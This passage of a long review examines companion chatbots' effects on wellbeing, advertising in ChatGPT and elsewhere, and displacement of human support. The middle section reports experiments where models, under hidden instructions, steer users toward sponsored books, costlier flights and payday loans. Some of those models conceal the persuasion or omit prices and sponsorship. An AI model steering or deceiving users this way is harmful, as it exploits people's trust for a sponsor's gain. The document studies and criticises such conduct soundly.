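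Wanting also rose for about 68% of participants, so most people would be classed as dependent if their liking for the chatbot fell. People with relationship-avoiding chatbots tended to like them more over time, which kept them out of the dependency group. Some of the difference between the chatbots may therefore only reflect people getting bored with the warmer one.

The statistical evidence for the one-in-23 figure is weak. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A standard two-sided test would give about 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the one-in-11 figure is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. Both figures show that more people came to miss something they enjoyed less. Dependence might begin this way, but many of these people would probably have forgotten the chatbot a week later.

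### Heavier use and worse outcomes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of similar length with ChatGPT itself, run by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The team asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

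None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had.

The paper's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported several effects of the conditions, including that people who used a voice seemed slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. That analysis adjusted for daily time with the chatbot, even though the assigned chatbot had affected how much time people spent. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. The adjustment in effect compares someone who talked for six minutes, which was ordinary for that group, with someone who typed for six minutes, which was unusually keen. If keen users tend to be lonelier, the voice will look protective even if it has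 no effect, so the later result is safer to rely on.

The link between heavy use and poor outcomes does not show that heavy use caused them. Suppose a man's flatmate moves out in the second week of the study. He has nobody to talk to in the evenings, so he spends longer with ChatGPT, and in the fourth week he reports being lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't account for this, because the flatmate left later. A break-up, an illness or a run of night shifts could have the same effect. The data would look the same if long conversations had instead taken up evenings the man might have spent making new friends.

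Most participants also showed little dependence. A week into the study, participants averaged 1.45 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. They used the chatbot for a little over five minutes a day, about what the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Across all groups, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could have caused these changes, since the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

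*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for two weeks and 319 for one day, to test whether AI use itself causes loneliness. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group (a coefficient of −0.099, p = 0.028). That group also reported more social interactions each day, and the difference widened over the two weeks. They did not spend significantly more or less time working.

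This is stronger evidence of cause than anything in the ChatGPT trial, but it doesn't isolate the effect of emotional use. Participants gave up all AI use, so some of the extra social contact may have come from asking a colleague, instead of AI, how to fix a spreadsheet. They also knew which group they were in, and anyone willing to give up AI for a study might expect to feel better without it. The effect on loneliness was small, and two weeks is too short to show whether it lasts.

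### Character.AI users a year later

The people in these trials talked with a chatbot because researchers asked them to, whereas users of companion apps choose to, and some continue for years. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports that an early Stanford study linked companionship-oriented use to lower wellbeing, particularly when people used the chatbot intensively or shared a lot about themselves. The study surveyed people only once, so it could not show whether the chatbot had made people unhappy or unhappy people had turned to it.

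*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the Stanford team, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It measured how much the chatbot was part of their daily lives, how much they used it for companionship, and how much they confided in it.

People who used the chatbot intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, and they used it more for companionship and confided in it more. But people who confided in it a lot at the start did not go on to use it more intensively than others. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

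People with a strong chatbot habit at the second survey had somewhat lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Multiplying this by the link between time with people and wellbeing (about 0.15) shows that the reduced time accounts for a drop in wellbeing of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in daily life.

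The paper's abstract attributes the lower wellbeing mainly to reduced contact with people, but the results don't support "mainly". After adjusting for in-person contact, intensive use was still associated with wellbeing 0.06 standard deviations lower, about three times the difference that contact explained. The remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't mean it was zero.

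Following people for a year also gives weaker evidence of cause and effect than one would hope, because use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing at the end. The links depend on use at the second survey, which people reported in the same questionnaire as their social contact and wellbeing. Someone whose closest friend had recently moved abroad might report more time with the chatbot, less time with people and lower wellbeing, all because of the move.

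Nearly two-thirds of the original group, 743 people, did not complete the second survey. The remaining sample would overstate how common long-term use is if many of them had made friends and lost interest in chatbots, and it would understate the harm if the people in the worst state had stopped answering. Zhang and colleagues included a correction for selective return when they modelled later use, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who didn't respond. The study also recruited existing users, so someone who tried the app for a weekend and deleted it was unlikely to be in the sample.

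Other research suggests that loneliness often comes before chatbot use. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* describes a study in which students who used chatbots for social support tended to start conversations when they were already lonely or in a bad mood. Those who frequently did this did not necessarily become lonelier over time. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tested both directions by following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Zhang's team cites it among the studies that link companion use with loneliness, problematic reliance or less offline contact. Loneliness could lead a student to use a chatbot, and that use could then prolong the loneliness.

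### Early signs of problematic use

It would help to recognise users who may develop a problem before they do. In a five-week experiment in 2024, participants talked with chatbots about personal matters and grew more attached to them, but no more dependent on them. Suh and colleagues contacted the participants a year later, and 114 answered questions about problematic use, such as preoccupation with the chatbot, lost sleep and hiding their use from others.

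The researchers compared these answers with the motives people had given a year earlier. People with stronger motives were more likely to report problematic use, whether they had turned to AI for escape, company, entertainment or practical help. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. People who reported problems tended to use AI to manage their feelings and get through difficulties, even if their original motive had been practical. Those with practical motives may have started with a task and moved on to their feelings, like the woman who only wanted help with an email.

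Part of this result may come from overlap between the two measures. The scale for problematic use includes a question about whether people turn to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to the definition of using AI for emotional purposes, so anyone who does this will score higher on both. The researchers also left out the original scale's questions about two of the clearest signs of lost control, irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered them.

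In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding conversations that were only role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours associated with overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort from the chatbot or letting it make important judgements. At least one appeared in 63% of the conversations, and signs of harm appeared in about 11%.

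Only about 10% of the users' messages contained any such behaviour, so the 63% is less alarming than it sounds. If those messages were scattered at random, a user who wrote ten messages would have a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.902^10), and a single request for comfort is hardly a sign of a problem. Nguyen and colleagues found no one behaviour that reliably went with harm, and they recommend that companies respond to repeated and combined signs instead of isolated ones. People who donate their conversations may also differ from people who would be embarrassed to.

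### When companions ease loneliness

In several experiments, talking with an AI companion made people less lonely, at least for a while. Julian De Freitas, who led much of this work and also the study of farewell messages, reviews it in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In his team's experiments, a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking with a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking with a human stranger. People felt better largely because they felt heard. Loneliness fell after single conversations and over a week of use.

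In another experiment, people texted every day with either an AI companion or a randomly chosen human peer. Texting with the human reduced loneliness more. The comparison was not perfectly fair. People had briefly met their human partner face to face, though that is an ordinary advantage of human company, and the chatbot may have started each day with no memory of the day before.

The review also describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general wellbeing afterward than students who did not get it. This does not necessarily contradict the UK trial, in which a month of personal conversations brought no benefit, because the studies made different comparisons. The UK researchers compared versions of a chatbot not trained for therapy, while the student study compared people using a product built to improve wellbeing with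 a group that did not have it.

### Why the results differ

The time span explains much of the disagreement. In the UK trial, relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood after conversations but left their wellbeing unchanged after a month, so a study that measured only immediate mood would have found a benefit that a month-long study of wellbeing would not. A person can feel less lonely after each conversation and still be as lonely at the end of the month as she was at the start, because the conversations have not given her human company.

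What the chatbot replaces matters just as much. Companions did better than YouTube and worse than a human peer, and a user might be giving up either. The chatbot is probably an improvement for the retired man if he would otherwise spend the evening watching television, but probably not for the student if he would otherwise be at dinner with his flatmates. Researchers can measure the value of the conversation against an alternative they choose, but they can't learn from that experiment which alternative a particular user is giving up.

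The studies also involved different people. Participants in the month-long trials were adults who mostly used the chatbot for a few minutes a day because researchers had asked them to. Nearly three-quarters of those in the ChatGPT trial had never used a companion app. The Character.AI users had sought out their characters and could talk with them for as long as they liked.

It is not yet clear who is most susceptible. In the ChatGPT trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it socially reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use. Trust may lead to dependence, or people may come to trust a chatbot because they depend on it. Suh's team examined personal characteristics including loneliness, impulsivity and mental health, and found that only age was reliably associated with problematic use. However, their sample of 114 people was too small to rule out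 the others.

Even a large trial can miss severe harm if it is rare. Suppose relationship-seeking chatbots lowered the emotional health of one user in a hundred by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, well inside the UK trial's margin of error, and researchers would report "no discernible effect". At that rate, a product with a hundred million users would harm a million of them. The people most at risk are hard to study in a trial, because no ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to use such a chatbot for a month.

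## How an assistant can steer choices for a sponsor

Companies can pay to influence what a chatbot recommends even when the user isn't attached to it or doesn't like it much. Suppose the woman with the tense email comes back a week later and asks how she can sleep better. A company that makes a meditation app would like the chatbot to mention its name, and the chatbot's developer may be willing to sell it that chance.

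### Beside the answer, inside it, or drawn from it

The chatbot company could make money from her question in three ways, and she would need to know different things in each case to choose freely.

In the simplest case, the answer suggests a fixed bedtime and a breathing exercise, and a separate box underneath, marked "Sponsored", advertises the app. She needs to know that the app's maker paid for the box, and that the answer would have been the same without the payment. She can see the label, but she has to take the company's word that the answer is independent.

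The company could instead sell a place in the answer, so that the chatbot recommends the app in the same friendly voice it uses for the breathing exercise. This is sponsored steering, in which the system uses its own advice to push a user towards an option someone has paid to promote. The word "Sponsored" next to the app's name would disclose only the payment, but she would also need to know which apps the chatbot would otherwise have suggested and what it left out about them.

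Or the company could show her no adverts during the conversation and use what she wrote to choose adverts for later. Three days on, she is looking at a friend's holiday photographs and sees an advert for a weighted blanket. The advert may be clearly labelled and truthful, but she doesn't know what the company inferred from her conversation, how long it will keep that information, or how to make it stop. Some people would respond by holding back. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 US users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if adverts arrived.

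A product can combine these arrangements. ChatGPT's adverts appear beside the answer, and OpenAI uses the conversation to choose them.

### Chatbot advertising in 2026

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it planned to show adverts in ChatGPT, two days after Google had insisted that it had no current plans for adverts in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). The adverts started on 9 February for logged-in US adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI (2026) promised that adverts would not influence answers, that adverts would always be labelled and visually separate, and that advertisers would receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI matches adverts to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and reactions to adverts. Users can turn off personalisation or delete their advertising data. Those on the free plan can also turn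 off adverts if they accept fewer messages a day.

Within six weeks, OpenAI's advertising business was bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). By 31 August the rate was $1 billion, or roughly a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, as OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83. SiliconANGLE reports a target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue by the end of the year.

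In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or bid for results such as purchases. OpenAI can charge this way and still keep its promise that answers will be independent, but it earns more when a conversation leads to shopping, and the temptation to break that promise will grow with the revenue.

In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but didn't publish the figures. Trust is also a weak check on a chatbot's independence, because users will keep trusting a chatbot that steers them if they can't tell it is doing so.

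OpenAI's rules also bar adverts from the accounts of people who say they are under 18, or whom it predicts to be, and from appearing near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. The topic rule depends heavily on the software that sorts conversations, which could classify a question about sleeping badly after a quarrel at work as mental health or as office life. The rule also covers only where an advert appears, and nothing in the launch post stops a conversation about low mood on Monday from influencing which advert appears beside a recipe on Thursday. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reports that US advertisers can now reach people who have not logged in, and because the age rule applies to accounts, it does not obviously protect a child who isn't using one.

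In September OpenAI went further and began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how someone who clicks an advert can talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI clearly marks these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. These agents persuade through conversation, but the user has chosen to talk to the seller and knows it, as she would in a shop.

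Meta has taken the third route. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the adverts and posts they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who had chatted about hiking, for example, might later see adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for this purpose. Ji and colleagues report that Google uses both the question and the generated answer to choose adverts for its AI search summaries, and that Microsoft says it uses signals from conversations to make adverts more relevant.

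A serious argument for advertising is that somebody has to pay for the free plan. Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model of a company that chooses the quality, number of adverts and price of each plan. Without adverts, the company offers nothing useful to people who would pay very little, because a good cheap plan would tempt richer customers to switch to it. Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve these people. But in the middle plans, adverts spoil part of the service. This leaves customers on the advert-free plan with a worse alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. Under some conditions, consumers as a whole do best when adverts are limited but not banned. The model assumes a company without competitors, unlike OpenAI, but it shows how adverts can raise prices even for people who never see them.

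### An experiment with 2,012 readers

OpenAI has promised not to sell sponsors preferential treatment in its answers. To test how well such treatment would work, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the books each person saw as sponsored, so the sponsored books were, on average, no better or worse than the rest. People choosing without any influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

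Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three American (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2). The chatbot showed suggestions in a row that people could swipe through. In one of its four versions, the sponsored book came first, with its original description. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of those three carried a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

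| How the study promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
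| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade them significantly raised that share, to 61.2% from 26.8% when the chatbot only put sponsored books first. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

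#### Labels and detection

Surprisingly, the labels and warning seem to have left most of the persuasion intact. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, though the margin of error allows for a real drop of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also tested the two versions in separate studies, without labels in January and with labels in February, so other differences between the groups could have hidden an effect or produced one.

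People who said they had noticed any bias pointed out the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but on average about 80% of the books they pointed out were sponsored, which gives the 17.9% in the table. The score was low mainly because most people did not suspect the chatbot at all.

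The 35.1% in the labelled version may be less bad than it looks. Participants could see the word "Sponsored" on the screen, so many presumably knew which books were sponsored but did not think of the chatbot's advice as biased. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not use it to judge what the chatbot told them.

When the model concealed its aim, it persuaded fewer people because it had to be less forceful. It still persuaded considerably more people than placement alone, and its detection score fell by about half. A company worried about its reputation might well prefer this version.

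#### The $1 test

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had produced "genuine conviction", reasoning that people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from the result. In every group, more than 60% of people gave up a book worth several dollars for one dollar, so most cannot have wanted it much. The test does show that people valued their books about as much whether or not they faced persuasion when choosing. People also enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page, but were no more confident that the book suited them.

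The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share of people keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests the labels had not made them feel informed.

#### Selling by neglect

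The persuasive models' obvious technique was to praise the sponsored books, using superlatives and emotional language for nearly all of them and hardly any of the others. They rarely made things up, but they linked sponsored books more often to what the person had said about themselves and wrote 67 more words about them.

Praise was so universal, however, that it could not explain why some people chose the sponsored book and others did not. The two best predictors were attaching caveats to the alternatives and describing them too flatly to tempt anyone. Matching the sponsored book to the person came third. The researchers did not control which techniques the models used, so these links may partly reflect the kind of conversation. But they make sense. The woman who wants to sleep better could discount gushing praise for a meditation app if she noticed it, but she is unlikely to notice that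 the free alternative got one dull sentence and a remark that some users find it repetitive.

The experiment measured what models can do when they are told to sell, and is not evidence that any current assistant does this. Choosing the wrong book also does little harm, and people would probably be more careful when choosing a pension. On the other hand, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser would pay to reach the people most likely to want the product.

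### Adverts woven into ordinary answers

People in a shopping experiment know that they are choosing a product, but *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested adverts in conversations on any topic. Its chatbot worked out the user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product from a list of 6,556 and mentioned it in the answer. Someone who asked for help planning a trip might get a good itinerary that featured a particular brand. The 179 participants used a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts.

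People rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts, perhaps because naming a product makes advice sound more specific. When the chatbot disclosed its adverts, people found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. Many called the practice manipulative once they understood what the chatbot had been doing.

Even with the disclosure, 49.15% of participants noticed no adverts. That would be 29 people out of 59, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The disclosure was at the bottom right of the screen, and very few people clicked on it. Several asked the chatbot about the adverts instead, which is sensible but only helps if the company has the chatbot answer truthfully.

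Tang's disclosure lowered people's trust, while the labels in the book experiment barely changed what people chose. Ibrahim and Cheng's banners warning of flattery had similarly mixed results. People can trust an adviser a little less and still take the advice, particularly if they have no other adviser.

### What models do with a hint

A company might be able to steer its users without ordering the model to persuade anyone. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions named a few airlines that paid the site extra commission and suggested, but did not require, that the model favour them. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights with similar schedules, one of them sponsored and about twice as expensive.

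Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off from details such as their occupation, and to 49% of those who seemed poor.

To see what was driving these choices, the researchers varied the commission and the user's wealth and fitted this formula:

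P(recommends sponsored flight) = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in preference training, c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The number α measures the model's general lean towards the sponsor, β the weight it gives to the user's money, and γ the weight it gives to the company's. A price gap of $700 is 70% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000. A model with a high β is therefore less likely to recommend the sponsored flight to the first person than to the second.

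Most models favoured the sponsor and also responded to the user's wealth, but few responded consistently to the size of the commission. They acted on the suggestion to favour the sponsor, apparently without working out what would earn the company most, and held back mainly when the price would obviously strain the user's budget. This is better than maximising the company's earnings, but it gives little protection to users who look as if they can afford to overpay.

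Even when users had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average, although the models with the highest rates were mostly weaker ones.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of these conversations, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in practically all of them. These alternatives cost substantially more, though mentioning an alternative can be helpful. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stops, but the models misled people by omission. When they brought up the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least inclined to recommend sponsored flights, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned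 one. This may be because models often treat their hidden instructions as confidential.

Instructions could also reduce the problem, though not reliably. Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. The researchers do not explain why. A company that added such an instruction in good faith would have to test whether it worked.

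### Asking for a table

Users can also give the assistant instructions. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten models with public weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Without any countermeasure, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

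| The user's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| First list every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The title overstates the table's effect. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone produced nearly all of the effect. A user who states what she wants is therefore hard to steer away from it. Asking the chatbot to be independent leaves the decision to the chatbot, and some models behaved much as before.

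The result looks solid. The starting rates depended on which model judged the replies (the 46.9% became 65% or 71% with other judges), but the rate after the table request stayed below 2% with every judge.

Flights are a favourable case, though, because they are easy to compare on price and the models in this test were given both flights. In a real product, the company's software would select the flights to fetch, and a table of five sponsored options would look as neutral as one without sponsors. The qualities that matter in a meditation app, and even more so in a therapist, don't fit in a table. People also have to suspect something before they think of asking, and most participants in the book experiment suspected nothing.

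Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In a separate test, the models had hidden instructions to promote three payday lenders, which offer small, very expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress. The open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers did not try the table request here, but they argue that it would not help because someone desperate for money is in no position to shop around.

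The counts of 958 and 200 are probably too high. A program counted any reply that named one of the lenders or used a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promoting them. The researchers read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. Even so, Wu's team found that GPT-5.1, a newer model, recommended predatory loans 71% of the time. A comparison table helps with an overpriced flight, but it doesn't address the problem with a payday loan, which is that the assistant brought it up at all.

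### Whether closeness itself persuades

None of these users had any reason to feel close to the assistant. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year might be much easier to sell to, since people do buy from friends. In 1990 the marketing researchers Jonathan Frenzen and Harry Davis studied parties at which a hostess sells household goods to her guests, and found that guests were more likely to buy if they were close to her. But those guests knew that the hostess would benefit, and they bought partly as a favour to her. A user might want to do the same for a companion app's character, such as the Replika characters that express pleasure at being bought things, but it is less clear that anyone would buy a product to please ChatGPT.

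The large experiments on persuasion suggest that information persuades people more than rapport does. In the biggest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most effective instruction to the models was to give plenty of facts and evidence. An instruction to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's experiences and listens sympathetically, did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than a percentage point on average. The models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate, and a good deal of the information was wrong.

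A smaller trial from the same year seems to contradict this on personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and another team had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters when it was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, but it had no clear advantage without them. Maier and colleagues describe the advantage with those facts as a factor of about 1.8, but that is a ratio of odds. If a human debater would persuade someone half the time, GPT-4 with those facts would do so about 64% of the time. The larger trial is the better guide to the average effect of personalisation, which it found to be small.

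Both trials tested personalisation using only the kind of information a pollster would have. Someone who confides in a chatbot may reveal that she slept badly after a quarrel, is short of money this month, and gives in when people are kind to her. Neither trial tested how a persuader could use such details.

Experiments on conversational style, none of which involved selling anything, also give little support to the theory that warmth helps an assistant sell. Warmth did little to increase trust in the study by Kadambi's team, a friendlier tone made no difference to people's judgement in Cheng's study, and relationship-seeking chatbots raised reliance only slightly in Kirk's.

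The claim that intimacy makes people easy to sell to is plausible but has not been tested directly. These studies varied tone, information or sponsorship, but none of them let closeness grow and then tested whether people followed a paid recommendation. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving half the participants a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month and the other half a formal one, then having both chatbots recommend the same sponsored product in the same words.

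Closeness could be valuable to a sponsor even if it didn't persuade anyone. People who feel close to a chatbot tell it more, which improves targeting. They also talk to it more often, including late at night when they are tired, so the sponsor has more chances to reach them at a weak moment. And someone who thinks of the chatbot as a friend may feel that asking it for a neutral comparison table is a little insulting.

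### When the assistant does the buying

Users in the flight experiments still made the final choice. An agent that can complete a purchase takes over some of that choice, since people use one to avoid comparing flights themselves. Shopping with AI is already common. According to industry figures cited by Salvi and colleagues, about 23% of US consumers made a purchase with help from AI in December 2025, and one forecast suggests AI agents could bring in up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030. The 23% figure covers far more than purchases completed by an agent, and forecasts of this kind come from firms that advise the businesses concerned.

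If a woman tells an AI agent to book her a hotel near the station for under $150, a sponsor can influence the agent or pay the company that runs it, without having to persuade her. A small trade in influencing agents already exists. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that supply adverts to AI agents through a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The woman may see only a confirmation that a room meeting her conditions is booked for $148, and never learn that a quieter one was available for $110.

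To judge whether the agent had served her, she would need to see which hotels it considered, why it chose one over the others, and what the company earned from each. Some legal scholars want to go further and impose a duty of loyalty that would require the company to put her interests first whether or not she checked.

The company itself may not know whether its assistant is steering customers toward worse choices. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel assistants, points out that companies usually judge a new version by whether more people book. A booking counts the same whether the assistant's message helped someone find a better hotel or talked them into a worse one with a higher commission. The paper found no public measure that distinguishes these cases for any travel assistant in use.

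## How AI support can displace human help

A chatbot's advice can change whom a user turns to even when nobody has paid to influence it. If the woman with the tense email had not asked a chatbot how to sleep better, she might have asked her sister, who would have wanted to know what was keeping her awake. Diversion from human support happens when people confide in or seek help from friends, family and professionals less, and from the system more. It can happen even when the system's advice is good.

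AI support can displace human help in four ways. Time with a chatbot can replace time with people. Good experiences with it can change whom someone prefers to confide in. A chatbot can speak against the people in a user's life, or encourage the user to keep secrets from them. And it can fail to refer someone who needs urgent or professional care. Each of these can happen without the others, so each needs separate evidence. A student who skips dinners to talk to a chatbot may still ring his mother when something goes badly wrong. A person with plenty of friends could get dangerous reassurance about chest pain from a single conversation.

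### Less time with other people

An evening with a companion app may replace time with friends, or only time watching television. The best evidence that it replaces some time with people is the trial in which giving up all AI for two weeks, including at work, led people to report more social contact.

Heavier users of Character.AI also spent less time with others in person, but Zhang and colleagues asked about this only in their second survey, so they can't tell whether heavy users had cut down on company during the year or had always seen few people. The link was about equally strong for how intensively people used the chatbot, how much they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. That is what one would expect if the hours spent mattered more than the intimacy, since role-playing an adventure can take up as much time as confiding.

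Zhang and colleagues add that the user's friends lose something too. If the retired man stops ringing his old friend, the friend also loses their conversations. A survey of chatbot users would miss this because it wouldn't include the friend.

A five-minute conversation with a general-purpose assistant can replace the one phone call in which someone would have told a friend that something was wrong. This can happen even though most people who use these assistants spend too little time with them to replace a social life.

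### A change in whom people confide in

Shi and colleagues argue that one good experience of confiding in a chatbot makes the next more likely. The first often happens while someone is using the chatbot for a task. Someone who wants help wording an apology admits feeling guilty about a fight with a partner, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor mentions being frightened. The reply is kinder than they expected, so they think of the chatbot sooner next time. Once they have an easier option, they may start to see the ordinary drawbacks of confiding in a friend as reasons not to call.

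Shi and colleagues' main evidence comes from the 28-day ChatGPT trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather confide in a person or an AI about personal matters. They initially preferred people.

| Assigned conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal topics | Little change | Little change |

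Shi and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. The figures can't be percentage points from a simple choice between AI and humans, because AI would then have gained exactly what humans lost, and the two changes aren't equal.

Relative changes in a two-way choice don't fit well either. If h is the share of the personal-topics group who preferred humans at the start, then 0.103h = 0.116(1 − h), so h is about 53%. The same calculation gives about 64% for the open-ended group. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap this wide between groups of roughly 330 people. Participants therefore probably rated humans and AI separately or could express no preference, and in either case the percentages could be percentage points or relative changes.

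A rise of 11.6 percentage points would mean that about one person in nine had moved towards AI. But if 20% had preferred AI at the start, a relative rise of 11.6% would be only 2.3 points, or about one person in 43.

#### How this fits with the trial's main results

In the same trial, the assigned topic had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This is compatible with the change in preference, because many people have no serious trouble in a given month and their preference could change before they had occasion to act on it. Time with people is also a poor measure of confiding, since someone can have lunch with the same colleagues every day and tell them less.

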